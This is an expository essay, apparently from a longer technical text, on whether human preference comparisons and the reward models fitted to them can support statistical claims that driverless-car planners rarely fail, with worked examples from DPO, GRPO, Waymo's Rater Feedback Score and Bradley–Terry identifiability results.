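# Whether Human Preference Comparisons Can Support Safety Claims About Rare Failures

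## What a rare-failure claim states and what a comparison label records

In a human preference comparison, a person looks at two behaviours of a machine and picks the better one. Engineers use many of these judgements to tune learned controllers, which are trained systems that choose actions, such as the planner that sets a driverless car's path for the next few seconds. They often fit a reward model, a learned function that gives higher scores to the preferred behaviours, and then train the controller to earn high scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this could work for simulated robots and Atari games with half an hour to five hours of human time per task. Developers of language models, mobile robots and driving systems have since adopted the method.

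A rare-failure claim is a claim that a system's rate of some serious failure is below a very small threshold. People who approve driverless cars need such claims because the most worrying failures rarely occur in tests. Anyone who has to approve a controller tuned on preference comparisons needs to know whether those comparisons can support a claim like this.

Suppose a developer tunes a driverless-car planner on 50,000 pairs of trajectories, where a trajectory is the car's path and speed over a few seconds. For each pair, a person marked the better trajectory. The developer claims with 95% confidence that the planner causes fewer than one serious collision per million scenarios, and offers the labels as part of the evidence. An assessor has to decide how strongly the labels support that claim.

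Safety engineers already have methods for claims like this. In scenario-based testing, testers put the car through short, specified sequences of traffic events, chosen because they are difficult, instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), the subject of the standard ISO 21448, deals with hazards that come from a system's limitations when nothing is broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. A safety case is a document that uses the evidence to make a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer's million-scenario claim would normally be part of a safety case.

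### The five parts of the claim

The developer's sentence leaves out part of its claim. The full claim is that (1) a particular version of the planner, (2) driving the mix of situations it will meet in service, (3) causes a serious collision (4) in fewer than one scenario per million, and that (5) the developer reached this limit by a procedure that sets it too low at most 5% of the time. If any part is missing, nobody can test the others.

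A rare-failure claim needs to specify the system version. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual statistical models assume a constant chance of failure, and that software updates can break this assumption. Preference tuning is a software update, so test drives from before the tuning tested a different controller. If the claim refers only to "the planner", the assessor can't tell which drives count.

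The failure event also needs a careful definition. Zhao and colleagues note that "failure" in this literature can mean a crash, a fatality, a near miss or a human driver taking over. Some of these are far more frequent than others. The running example is harder to define because it counts only collisions that the car *caused*. If the planner brakes hard for a shadow and another car hits it from behind, someone must have decided in advance whether that counts. Otherwise the developer can decide after seeing the results.

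The operational distribution is how often each scenario occurs in real use. Without it, a count of test failures can't be converted into a real-world failure rate, because a test set can differ greatly from ordinary driving. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built *WOD-E2E*, a public dataset from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, by searching about 6.4 million miles of driving logs for rare and difficult situations and, after a manual check, keeping roughly 0.03% of the mileage. A planner that fails seriously in 1% of these scenes would have a far lower failure rate on the road. But if the share of mileage approximates the share of scenarios, these scenes alone would produce three failures per million scenarios, three times what the developer's claim allows.

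A failure rate needs a unit. Assessors can count failures per mile, per trip or per scenario, but a scenario has no natural length. An hour of driving contains 360 ten-second scenarios or 60 one-minute scenarios, so the same collisions give a rate per scenario six times higher when the developer uses one-minute scenarios. With ten-second scenarios, one collision per million scenarios is one in about 2,800 hours of driving.

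Confidence describes the test procedure. A confidence of 95% means that if the developer repeated the whole test many times, the computed upper limit (the bound) would be at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. Zhao and colleagues report that various standards call for confidence in this sense, which they distinguish from a probability that the true rate lies in some range. Without a confidence level, a developer could run ten scenarios without a collision, report an observed rate of zero, and claim to meet any limit.

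### The failure rate as a weighted sum

With the first three parts settled, the rate has an exact definition. The failure rate is the probability that the controller fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational distribution:

$$\theta = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that scenario $x$ occurs, $f(x)$ is the probability that the controller fails in it, and the sum runs over all scenarios. Zhao and colleagues write the same quantity as an integral over scenarios in which every speed, position and weather condition is fixed, so the controller either fails in $x$ or does not. They also give a grouped form, in which each $x$ is a family of similar scenarios and $f(x)$ is the fraction of the family in which the controller fails, weighted by how often each member occurs.

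Some invented figures for the running example show how the sum behaves.

| Group of scenarios | Share of all scenarios | Chance of a serious collision | Collisions per million scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 95% | 1 in 10 million | 0.10 |
| Turning across traffic | 4.99% | 2 in a million | 0.10 |
| Debris on the road at night | 0.01% | 5 in a thousand | 0.50 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.70 |

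The planner meets the claim, at 0.7 collisions per million. Nearly three quarters of those collisions involve night-time debris, which appears in one scenario in ten thousand. If such debris becomes twice as common, for example because the service expands to roads near a quarry, the total rises to about 1.2 and the claim becomes false, even though the planner hasn't changed. If the developer had drawn the 50,000 labelled pairs at random from ordinary driving, about five of them would show debris at night.

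### What the annotator sees and records

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two video clips, each one or two seconds long. The contractor could pick one, mark the two as equally good, or say they could not be compared, in which case the pair did not enter the database. An answer took three to five seconds on average. The two clips usually began from different starting points, whereas work on driving and navigation tends to hold the scene fixed. In the strict sense, a comparison label records a judgement that one of two behaviours in the same situation is better, but not how good either is.

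*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent case, which tuned the navigation of mobile robots. Annotators saw an image from the robot's camera with two possible paths drawn over it. They chose the safer or more appropriate path, considering obstacle clearance, collision risk, people nearby and progress towards the goal. Each scene had four candidate paths, one of which the robot had taken. The team made the other three by rotating, lengthening or shortening that path. The more than 1.1 million comparisons therefore mostly concern paths that no robot drove, and the same may well be true of the 50,000 pairs in the running example. An assessor should ask whether the released planner produced any of them.

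A comparison label depends on what the annotator sees. The 21 survey participants in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) watched simplified top-down animations without camera footage, so that they had the same information as the system. A hazard missing from the animation could not affect their votes. Some labels do not come from people at all. In *DriveCritic* (2025), a dataset of driving trajectory pairs, a fixed rule supplied some of the training labels and the language model GPT-5 supplied the others, with 82% accuracy on a human-verified test set.

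There are still good reasons to collect comparisons. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each. About half the workers gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and the others only picked the larger of two. The researchers converted the numbers into rankings so they could compare the two kinds of answer. On city distances, people who compared directly made 17% errors and finished in 84 seconds, against 46% and 305 seconds for people who gave numbers. Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors in all seven tasks, though for rating advertising taglines the error rates were close, at 29% and 31%. People who give scores drift over time, and some are more generous than others; a comparison avoids both problems. But the experiments measured how well people put things in order, and a worker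 who correctly says that one city pair is farther apart than another has not given either distance.

The same gap exists in driving. A stored comparison consists of a context, a preferred response and a rejected response (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). In one of the developer's 50,000 pairs, the car either stays patiently behind a slow vehicle or overtakes it legally, and both options are acceptable driving. Raters saw pairs of this kind in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). In another of the developer's pairs, the car hits a cyclist at 20 km/h in one trajectory and at 40 km/h in the other. The annotator picks a winner in each pair, and the two records have the same form. The assessor cannot tell from either record whether the winner was good driving or a serious collision.

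Annotators sometimes do supply this information, but the pipeline discards it. The interface that Seneviratne and colleagues built let annotators answer "both bad", which an assessor would want to know. The team left those answers out of reward learning, along with "no preference", because a pair without a winner does not fit a record with a preferred and a rejected entry.

A comparison label also doesn't record how much better the preferred option is. Whitfill (2025), writing about language models in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argues that rankings alone cannot settle trade-offs between cases, such as correcting a factual error in one answer against improving the style of another. For the planner, a pair decided by whether a cyclist survives and a pair decided by smoother braking each count as one comparison.

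### Absolute labels, and labels that only look absolute

An absolute label is a judgement of a single behaviour against a fixed standard. The labellers in *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) marked each of ten possible actions in a driving scene as safe, unsafe or reasonable. Because labels like these can be counted, they can be used to calculate a failure rate, which is a weighted count.

A dataset's name does not reliably show whether it holds comparisons or absolute scores. Xu and colleagues use the term "preference labels", but their raters scored each trajectory from 0 to 10, with 6 as the minimum for safe and feasible driving. The assessor also has to read the scoring rules. A trajectory starts at 10 and loses 2 points for a violation of safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together. A trajectory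 can therefore score 8 after one safety violation or two inefficiencies, and either way it clears the threshold. The scores are absolute, but they do not isolate the event in the developer's claim.

In the opposite case, a label concerns safety but is still relative. For *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), annotators recorded whether a planned trajectory added any threat beyond that of an expert's trajectory in the same scene. They were instructed to judge the added risk, not whether the scene was perfect. If the expert drove too close to a truck and the planner does the same, the label records no added threat.

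### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Developers report the results of preference tuning in several ways, and it is easy to slide from one to the next. "People prefer it" is a claim about people's choices between options, and comparison labels support it directly. What people want from a car need not be safety, though. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tuned a planner towards an "aggressive" driving style, because some drivers like one, while trying to keep it within safety constraints. (Their reward measured closeness to example trajectories in that style, so this is an illustration of what a preference can be about rather than a test of comparison labels.)

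"It is safer than the old version" is a claim about the ratio of two failure rates, so supporting it requires measurements of failures, or at least of near misses. Seneviratne and colleagues ran a four-legged robot 135 times through three cluttered settings and found that tuning against the reward model cut collisions and safety interventions by an average of 80.1% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that preference data can make a controller safer. Averaged over all the settings, however, their published results still show about 0.2 such events per run with the improved controller, or about 200,000 per million runs. The settings were deliberately hard, so this figure doesn't estimate the failure rate in daily use, but it shows that a large relative improvement can still leave many failures.

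The developer claims that the new planner "fails less often than X", and neither of the other statements implies this. If the old planner caused 40 serious collisions per million scenarios and the new one causes 20, the new one is much safer but still exceeds the target of 1 per million. The developer's claim can also be true of a planner that got worse, going from 0.3 collisions per million to 0.8. To infer the new planner's failure rate from its ratio to the old one's, the developer would also need a bound on the old planner's rate for the same event and operational distribution, and that bound is itself a rare-failure claim.

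## How human comparisons are turned into a reward model and a controller

The developer uses its 50,000 labels to train the planner in several steps, and the choices people make at each step limit what the labels can show later. Engineers usually collect examples of the current controller's driving, ask annotators to compare segments of it, fit a reward model to the answers and train the controller to score highly on that model. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes these steps as repeating phases, so each round of comparisons covers the behaviour of a newer controller. Driving teams often train without a reward model, and some also train without annotators.

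### Choosing the moments to label

Most driving is uneventful, so teams search their logs for moments when the car could reasonably act in more than one way. For the Waymo dataset WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues defined 11 scenario categories, such as construction zones, cyclists and debris, and searched for them with hand-written rules and a language model that can interpret images. The automatic search kept about 0.1% of the mileage, and human reviewers rejected roughly 70% of that, leaving 0.03%. The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each.

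Labellers pick one critical moment in each segment they rate: the earliest frame in which the event is visible on camera and the car has already begun to respond. If a planner uses the car's recent motion as an input, that motion may therefore indicate that something is happening. A good plan from that frame is then only weak evidence that the planner would have detected the hazard without this cue.

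Li and colleagues, who built a tuning method called TrajHF, identified the moments they used from takeovers, when a human driver took control from the system. They sorted takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used only those that concerned driving style, so a takeover because the car had missed an obstacle would not qualify.

An assessor should ask who chose the scenes and by what rule. If the developer collected a hundred times as many scenes of night-time debris as random sampling would give, and recorded that factor, a statistician can correct for it. But if an engineer picked scenes that looked interesting, nobody can work out from them how often such scenes occur in service.

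### Generating the candidates

Annotators need at least two behaviours to compare, and a machine usually generates them. At Waymo, an existing motion-prediction model produced up to 64 trajectories for each critical moment. Software sorted these by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and passed a varied set, usually fewer than 12, to the raters. The raters selected three. At least one had to be acceptable driving, and the other two had to show different behaviour that might be worse.

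The selection rule required raters to include an acceptable trajectory, so the best one in each scene never scored below the threshold of 6. Many of the third-ranked trajectories did score below 6, partly because the raters were looking for contrast. An assessor cannot tell from either result how often any planner fails. The proposals also came from a separate model, so they do not show what a planner under test would do.

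*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* describes a procedure that samples pairs at random from the current controller's behaviour. This is closer to what the assessor needs, though each round of tuning makes the earlier pairs less representative of that behaviour. The developer should be able to say which version of the planner produced each trajectory, and whether the car drove it or only planned it. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) argues that comparisons over long stretches are less reliable when the car did not carry out the whole plan. For this reason, its method uses no pairs and instead treats a moment as a negative example if a human takes over within the next six seconds.

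The number of failures among the candidates matters as much as where the candidates came from. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of driving methods, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that the question in many scenarios is which of several feasible trajectories is more appropriate. A dataset built around that question could contain almost no collisions. If only 12 of the developer's 50,000 pairs show a collision, the annotators made only 12 judgements involving collisions. The assessor should ask for that count, split into pairs where one option failed and pairs where both did.

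### Collecting the comparisons

Some pairs have no clear winner, and teams handle them differently. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip. *DriveJudge* (2026), which tests an automatic judge of driving against preference labels, took its pairs from *DriveCritic* and removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 862, so the judge's accuracy on those pairs describes only clear cases. An annotator who sees two collisions may well call the pair a tie, so dropping ties can remove the same pairs as dropping "both bad" answers.

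Teams also use rules to label pairs that nobody compared. In the test set of *DriveCritic*, the human driver's trajectory was preferred in 608 of the 663 pairs (91.7%) that traded staying in lane against making progress. Based on this result, a fixed rule made the human driver's trajectory the winner in every training pair of this kind. If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, about one in twelve of these labels is wrong. The errors are all in cases where the human driver did worse than the alternative, and a safety assessor would particularly want to see those cases.

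### Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

The next step turns winners and losers into scores. Engineers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the score that the reward model gives to trajectory A. Christiano and colleagues compare this score to an Elo rating in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The reward model is usually a neural network that scores each time step, and a trajectory's score is the sum of its step scores, as in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods.

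Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss over all pairs:

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log P(A_i \succ B_i) + (1 - y_i) \log\big(1 - P(A_i \succ B_i)\big) \big]$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 if the annotator chose A, 0 if the annotator chose B, and ½ for a tie under the half-vote rule.

In one of the developer's pairs, the car either overtakes a slow vehicle (A) or stays behind it (B). Suppose the untrained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that people choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 0.69. If the annotator chooses A, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.69$, about 0.37. If the annotator chooses B, it is $-\log 0.31$, about 1.17. The larger loss causes a larger correction, which lowers A's score and raises B's. A tie pulls the two scores together. Only the difference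 enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the label equally well.

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied this model to human comparisons of driving. They wrote 200 scenarios in which the car could no longer avoid a collision by braking, and asked two college-level raters which of two trajectories was more ethically appropriate. They then trained a controller on a reward that gave 70% of the weight to the learned score and 30% to hand-written safety terms. On the test scenarios, the controller minimised casualties only 42.5% of the time. In about half the scenarios it sacrificed its own car instead, which the raters had favoured. Removing the human feedback substantially improved the result.

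Two raters cannot represent people in general, but the experiment illustrates that a reward model can reproduce its raters' choices and still rank outcomes by something other than the number of people hurt. An assessor should ask how many people supplied the labels and how accurately the reward model predicts choices it was not trained on. The assessor should check this accuracy separately for pairs containing a failure, because good predictions on thousands of easy pairs about smooth braking can hide poor predictions on the few pairs with failures.

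### Tuning the controller against the score

When engineers train the controller to earn high scores, they usually add a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour, because the reward model is only reliable for driving like the driving it was fitted to. In the general form that Yang and colleagues give, with the signs rearranged, training looks for the controller $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[r(\tau)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

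The first term is the average score of the trajectories $\tau$ that the controller produces. The second term uses the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence to measure how far the new controller has moved from the starting controller $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which has usually learned to imitate human drivers. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a trajectory's new probability to its old one, averaged over the trajectories the new controller produces. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this movement.

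For a single scene, the best possible controller under this objective gives each trajectory a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting planner overtakes the slow vehicle 20% of the time and stays behind it 80% of the time, and the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, as before. The tuned planner then overtakes about 36% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.9% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The labels and the reward model are identical in both cases, so an assessor cannot predict what the planner will do from a description of the labels alone, and also needs the starting version, the value of $\beta$ and the length of training. Even a small KL divergence is no guarantee about rare behaviour, because it is an average and a rare event contributes little to it.

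Engineers need an algorithm to carry out this optimisation. Mbrice and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits the size of each update and trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without that second network. For each scene it samples a group of $K$ trajectories, scores them all, and computes an advantage for each:

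$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

Training then makes trajectories with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose all eight plans in a group are dangerous, with seven scoring 1 and one scoring 2. The plan that scored 2 gets an advantage of about 2.6, so training strongly reinforces it. This is a reasonable way to improve a planner, because the least bad plan is still better than the others, but a positive advantage does not show that a plan is safe.

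### TrajHF: tuning a planner towards aggressive driving

TrajHF, a system by Li and colleagues, applies GRPO to a planner that generates several possible trajectories for each scene. Its data come from the company Li Auto. The team used takeovers to find moments related to driving style, then used rules to pick the key frames in which the car changed speed or direction, and people checked a random sample. The resulting dataset has 4,489 clips of "aggressive" driving, of which 3,835 were used for training.

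The system samples eight trajectories per scene. Its reward for closeness to the recorded trajectory counts both the whole path and the end point. The team never fitted a reward model to comparisons. Instead of a KL penalty, the team added a behaviour-cloning term, which trains the tuned planner to keep assigning high probability to what the original planner would have done.

The team used human comparisons only to evaluate the planner. Five professional annotators compared pairs of trajectories for 199 clips, without knowing which planner had produced which, and chose the one that better matched the requested style. The tuned planner matched or beat the original in 75% of cases, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data did so in 65%. A tie counted in favour of both planners, so the 75% could be 10% wins and 65% ties. The team had also hand-picked the 199 clips because the original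 planner's style was clearly wrong in them.

Tuning also concentrated the planner on fewer manoeuvres. On the aggressive test clips, the proposals' average distance from the recorded trajectory fell from 1.49 to 1.12, but the closest proposal's distance rose from 0.77 to 0.88, and a measure of diversity fell from 0.36 to 0.26. The paper reports no collision counts for this experiment. It does report a score of about 94 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark that includes collisions, but it does not compare the planner before and after preference tuning there. An assessor could conclude from these results that the planner had become more aggressive, but could not estimate how that affected its failure rate.

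### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes from pairs to a tuned controller in one step. It relies on the formula for the best controller given above. If the tuned controller's probabilities depend on the scores in a known way, the scores can be read back from the probabilities: $r(\tau)$ equals $\beta \log\big(\pi(\tau)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\big)$ plus a constant that is the same for every trajectory in the scene. The constant cancels when this is put into the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves a loss that contains only the two controllers:

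$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred trajectory, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Training raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to that of $y_l$, measured against their probabilities under the starting controller. The method is simpler, but the developer no longer has a separate reward model to give an assessor. An assessor who wants to check how the system ranks a collision against a near miss has to work out the implied scores from the probabilities under the starting and trained controllers.

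Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also does not use paired comparisons. Each trajectory is labelled "desirable" or "undesirable", and training raises or lowers its probability relative to a reference level. The labels could be absolute if "undesirable" meant something like "caused a collision", but that depends on who or what applied them.

### Preferences that come from rules

In much of the driving research, software applies it. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, built their preference pairs with the NAVSIM simulator, which plays each planned trajectory forward for four seconds in a recorded scene where other road users do not react. The simulator then computes a score between 0 and 1:

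$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

The whole score is zero if either NC (no at-fault collision) or DAC (staying within the drivable area) is zero. The other terms are progress along the route (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C).

At each step, the team sampled 1,024 trajectories from the current planner. The winner was the one that best combined this score with closeness to the human driver's path. The loser was the trajectory closest to the human path among those scoring below 0.3, because the team wanted to suppress plans that look human but are unsafe. A smooth plan that avoids a collision, stays on the road and makes 80% of the possible progress, but gets zero for time to collision, scores 0.5, so it can never be the loser even though it leaves a dangerously small margin.

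DPO training raised the average benchmark score from 88.8 to 90.0 on a scale of 100, and the no-collision component from 97.9 to 98.5. Using the highest-scoring trajectory as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser raised the average only to 89.3, so more than half of the gain came from a better choice of loser. This suggests that an assessor needs to know how the pairs were built. The no-collision score is still 1.5 points below 100, which would mean about 180 at-fault collisions in the roughly 12,000 test samples if each collision lost full marks.

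Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with KTO in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. Their planner proposed trajectories, an offline evaluator scored them with the same NAVSIM rules, and the team kept the quarter closest to the human path. They labelled trajectories above one cut-off "desirable" and those below a lower cut-off "undesirable", and used the ones in between to set the reference level. The benchmark score rose from 88.3 to 89.6, but every KTO run also used a second training signal, so the gain cannot be credited to KTO alone.

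Other teams use different substitutes for human comparisons. Yang and colleagues describe one method in which a vision-language model picks the preferred option in each pair, and another that builds pairs from takeovers. The assessor should therefore ask how many of the 50,000 labels came from each source. If software produced most of them, the developer cannot present them as evidence of what people consider safe.

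Rule-based labels have the advantage of being derived from absolute results. Before the software in *DriveDPO* could pick a winner, it had to compute whether each trajectory caused a collision. An assessor should therefore ask for the raw simulator results as well as the pairs. But a failure count based on those results would only be as good as the simulator and its rules. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot capture every risk. Xu and colleagues give two examples: time to collision is hard to measure for a flock of birds, and a rule against leaving the road penalises a car that swerves partly off it to avoid an emergency. Both planners were also tested on a benchmark that uses the same formula as their training labels, so a hazard that the formula misses would be missing from both the training and the test.

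### Waymo's ratings and the Rater Feedback Score

People made the judgements in WOD-E2E, but Waymo's "preference labels" are ratings of single trajectories, with points deducted for each fault. Raters could step through the recorded scene to see how each trajectory would interact with what other road users did next. An assessor can learn more from these ratings than from a ranking of the same three trajectories, especially if the deductions are available by type.

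Much of that information disappears when Waymo uses the ratings to evaluate a planner. A new plan will rarely match any of the three rated trajectories exactly, so Xu and colleagues defined the Rater Feedback Score, which gives a plan credit for being near a good one. For each rated trajectory with rating $s$, the plan earns

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d - 1,\; 0)}$$

where $d$ is the plan's distance from that trajectory as a multiple of an allowance, using whichever of the lengthwise and sideways errors is larger. At 11 metres per second or more, the allowance after three seconds is 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways. After five seconds it is 7.2 and 1.8 metres. At low speeds it shrinks to half of this. The plan keeps the best result from the three trajectories, averaged over the two times, and any result below 4 is raised to 4.

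Even when compared with a trajectory rated 10, a plan falls to the floor score of 4 if it is about 1.4 metres off to the side after three seconds and 2.5 metres after five. Beyond that point, the score no longer depends on what the plan does. If all three rated trajectories turn left, a harmless right turn and a plan that drives into oncoming traffic both get 4. The floor also applies to plans that the raters did judge, so a plan that exactly follows a trajectory rated 0 still gets 4, unless it is also close to a better one.

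The allowance can also give a failing plan the top score. Suppose the best trajectory starts at 11 metres per second and stops within three seconds, 2 metres short of a pedestrian. A plan that stops 3 metres further would hit the pedestrian, but it is within the 4-metre allowance and still gets the full 10.

Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, used this score as a training reward. They took a vision-language model that had learned to predict trajectories from 94 hours of driving, and tuned it with GRPO on the 479 rated frames that Waymo had released, sampling eight plans per frame. The model's score on Waymo's hidden test set rose from 7.91 to 7.99, which won first place in the 2025 challenge. During such training, the floor removes the distinction that a safety assessor cares about, because a harmless unrated plan and a fatal one in the same group both get 4, and GRPO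 pushes both down equally. If all eight plans are at the floor, their advantages are all zero and the score gives no reason to prefer any of them.

The published results are averages over 11 categories of scenario, weighted equally regardless of how often each occurs on the road. A mean of 8 within a category could come from a planner that scores 8 in every scene, or from one that scores 10 in two thirds of them and gets the floor score in the rest. The recorded human driving averaged 8.13 on the validation set, and the best planners now score about the same on the hidden test set. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, report the highest published result on the test set, 8.135. When they applied the same method to the same driving model in a simulator, with separate training, the car still caused a collision in 7 of 300 runs. An assessor who is offered a Rater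 Feedback Score should ask how many plans got the floor score and have someone review each one.

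## Whether comparisons determine a failure rate

Comparison labels do not determine a failure rate, even if they are unlimited in number and free of annotator error. The labels rank behaviours, but a failure rate also depends on where in that ranking failure begins. Comparisons can bound the rate if the developer compares the new planner with another driver whose failure rate it knows. That bound is usually far too loose to support a claim of one collision per million scenarios.

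### Why the same labels fit any failure rate

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that adding any function of the context to the reward leaves every preference probability in the Bradley–Terry model unchanged, because the model uses only score differences. In driving, the context is the scenario. A reward model could score every trajectory in one scenario 10 points lower, leave the other scenarios unchanged, and fit the labels equally well.

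In the earlier example, overtaking a slow vehicle scored 1.2 and staying behind it scored 0.4. Subtracting 10 from both scores gives −8.8 and −9.6. The difference is still 0.8, so the model still predicts that people choose to overtake 69% of the time. But if a score below −4.75 counts as a failure, neither trajectory fails with the original scores and both fail after the subtraction. The recorded comparisons can therefore be the same whether both options in a scenario are collisions or both are fine.

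The same reasoning applies even if annotators have correctly compared every possible pair of trajectories within every scenario. For any set of scenarios that makes up a fraction $q$ of real driving, every trajectory in those scenarios could be a serious collision while no trajectory elsewhere is. The failure rate would then be $q$, and the order within each scenario could stay the same, so no label would change. Since $q$ can be any number from 0 to 1, the labels are consistent with every failure rate.

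An assessor knows from crash statistics and test drives, not from the comparisons, that most driving does not end in a collision. That knowledge is not enough to determine whether the planner fails in one scenario per million or ten per million.

Comparisons across scenarios help a little. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues often compared clips with different starting points, and judgements like these connect the scales of different scenarios. With enough of them, a developer could place all trajectories on a single scale, with one unknown constant instead of one per scenario. The failure rate would still be open. Suppose the scores of the planner's trajectories in real use follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a failure is any trajectory with a score below some cut-off:

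| Cut-off | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| −2.33 | 1 in 100 |
| −3.09 | 1 in 1,000 |
| −4.75 | 1 in a million |

The comparison data are identical in all three rows, because nobody asked the annotators where the cut-off was.

Removing the noise from people's choices doesn't solve this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that multiplying the reward by a positive number, or shifting every trajectory's total reward by the same constant, doesn't change a noiseless ordering of trajectories. Psychologists know the problem from questionnaires. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) notes that a person may judge one item more positively than another without finding either attractive.

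### What Bradley–Terry fitting recovers

Preference labels can be used to learn what Pukdee and colleagues call the conditional preference distribution, which gives the probability that people prefer one response to another for each context and pair of responses. They then work out when fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers these probabilities.

The model can represent only some combinations of choice probabilities. If people choose A over B 69% of the time and B over C 69% of the time, A's score must be 0.8 above B's and B's must be 0.8 above C's. A's score is then 1.6 above C's, which corresponds to people choosing A over C 83% of the time. If they choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three pairs.

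One way to guarantee that the model fits is to draw the winner and the loser independently within each context, for example from a good planner and a deliberately poor one. A trajectory's score is the logarithm of the ratio between how often it appears as a winner and how often it appears as a loser. A trajectory that appears three times as often as a winner as it does as a loser scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A mild collision can earn that score in a scenario where every candidate is a collision. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may fit badly when someone creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one. A driving team does this if it corrects a bad trajectory and labels the correction as the winner.

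When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest on average to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often. In the researchers' test with artificial preferences over 16 items, the average error in the predicted probabilities after about 131,000 comparisons was 2.8 percentage points when the model's assumption held and 6.6 points when it did not. More data reduced both errors, but no amount of data can eliminate the error caused by the misfit.

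Even when the model fits, the guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that annotators compared. Suppose that in one scenario they compare two acceptable trajectories with each other and two collisions with each other, but never an acceptable trajectory with a collision. A reward model could then fit these labels while ranking both collisions above both acceptable trajectories. A neural network might still learn the right order, but only by generalising from other scenarios.

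Pukdee and colleagues measure this kind of gap with a quantity called connectivity:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ over the test responses}}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two reward models that the training could produce, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores $f$ gives to the two responses in a pair. The variance is calculated within each context and then averaged over contexts. If two reward models agree on every compared pair but disagree about the test responses, connectivity is zero. The researchers' upper bound on the error in the learned score differences grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

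Accuracy also depends on the margin, which is the true score difference between two responses. A learned difference has the right sign as long as its error is smaller than the margin, so pairs with a large margin are easier to get right. The margin is probably large between a collision and a smooth stop, and small between a collision at 20 km/h and one at 22 km/h.

The team checked both factors on four public datasets of preferences between language-model answers. For each dataset, they trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs. They then tested all four models on answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following tasks.

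| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

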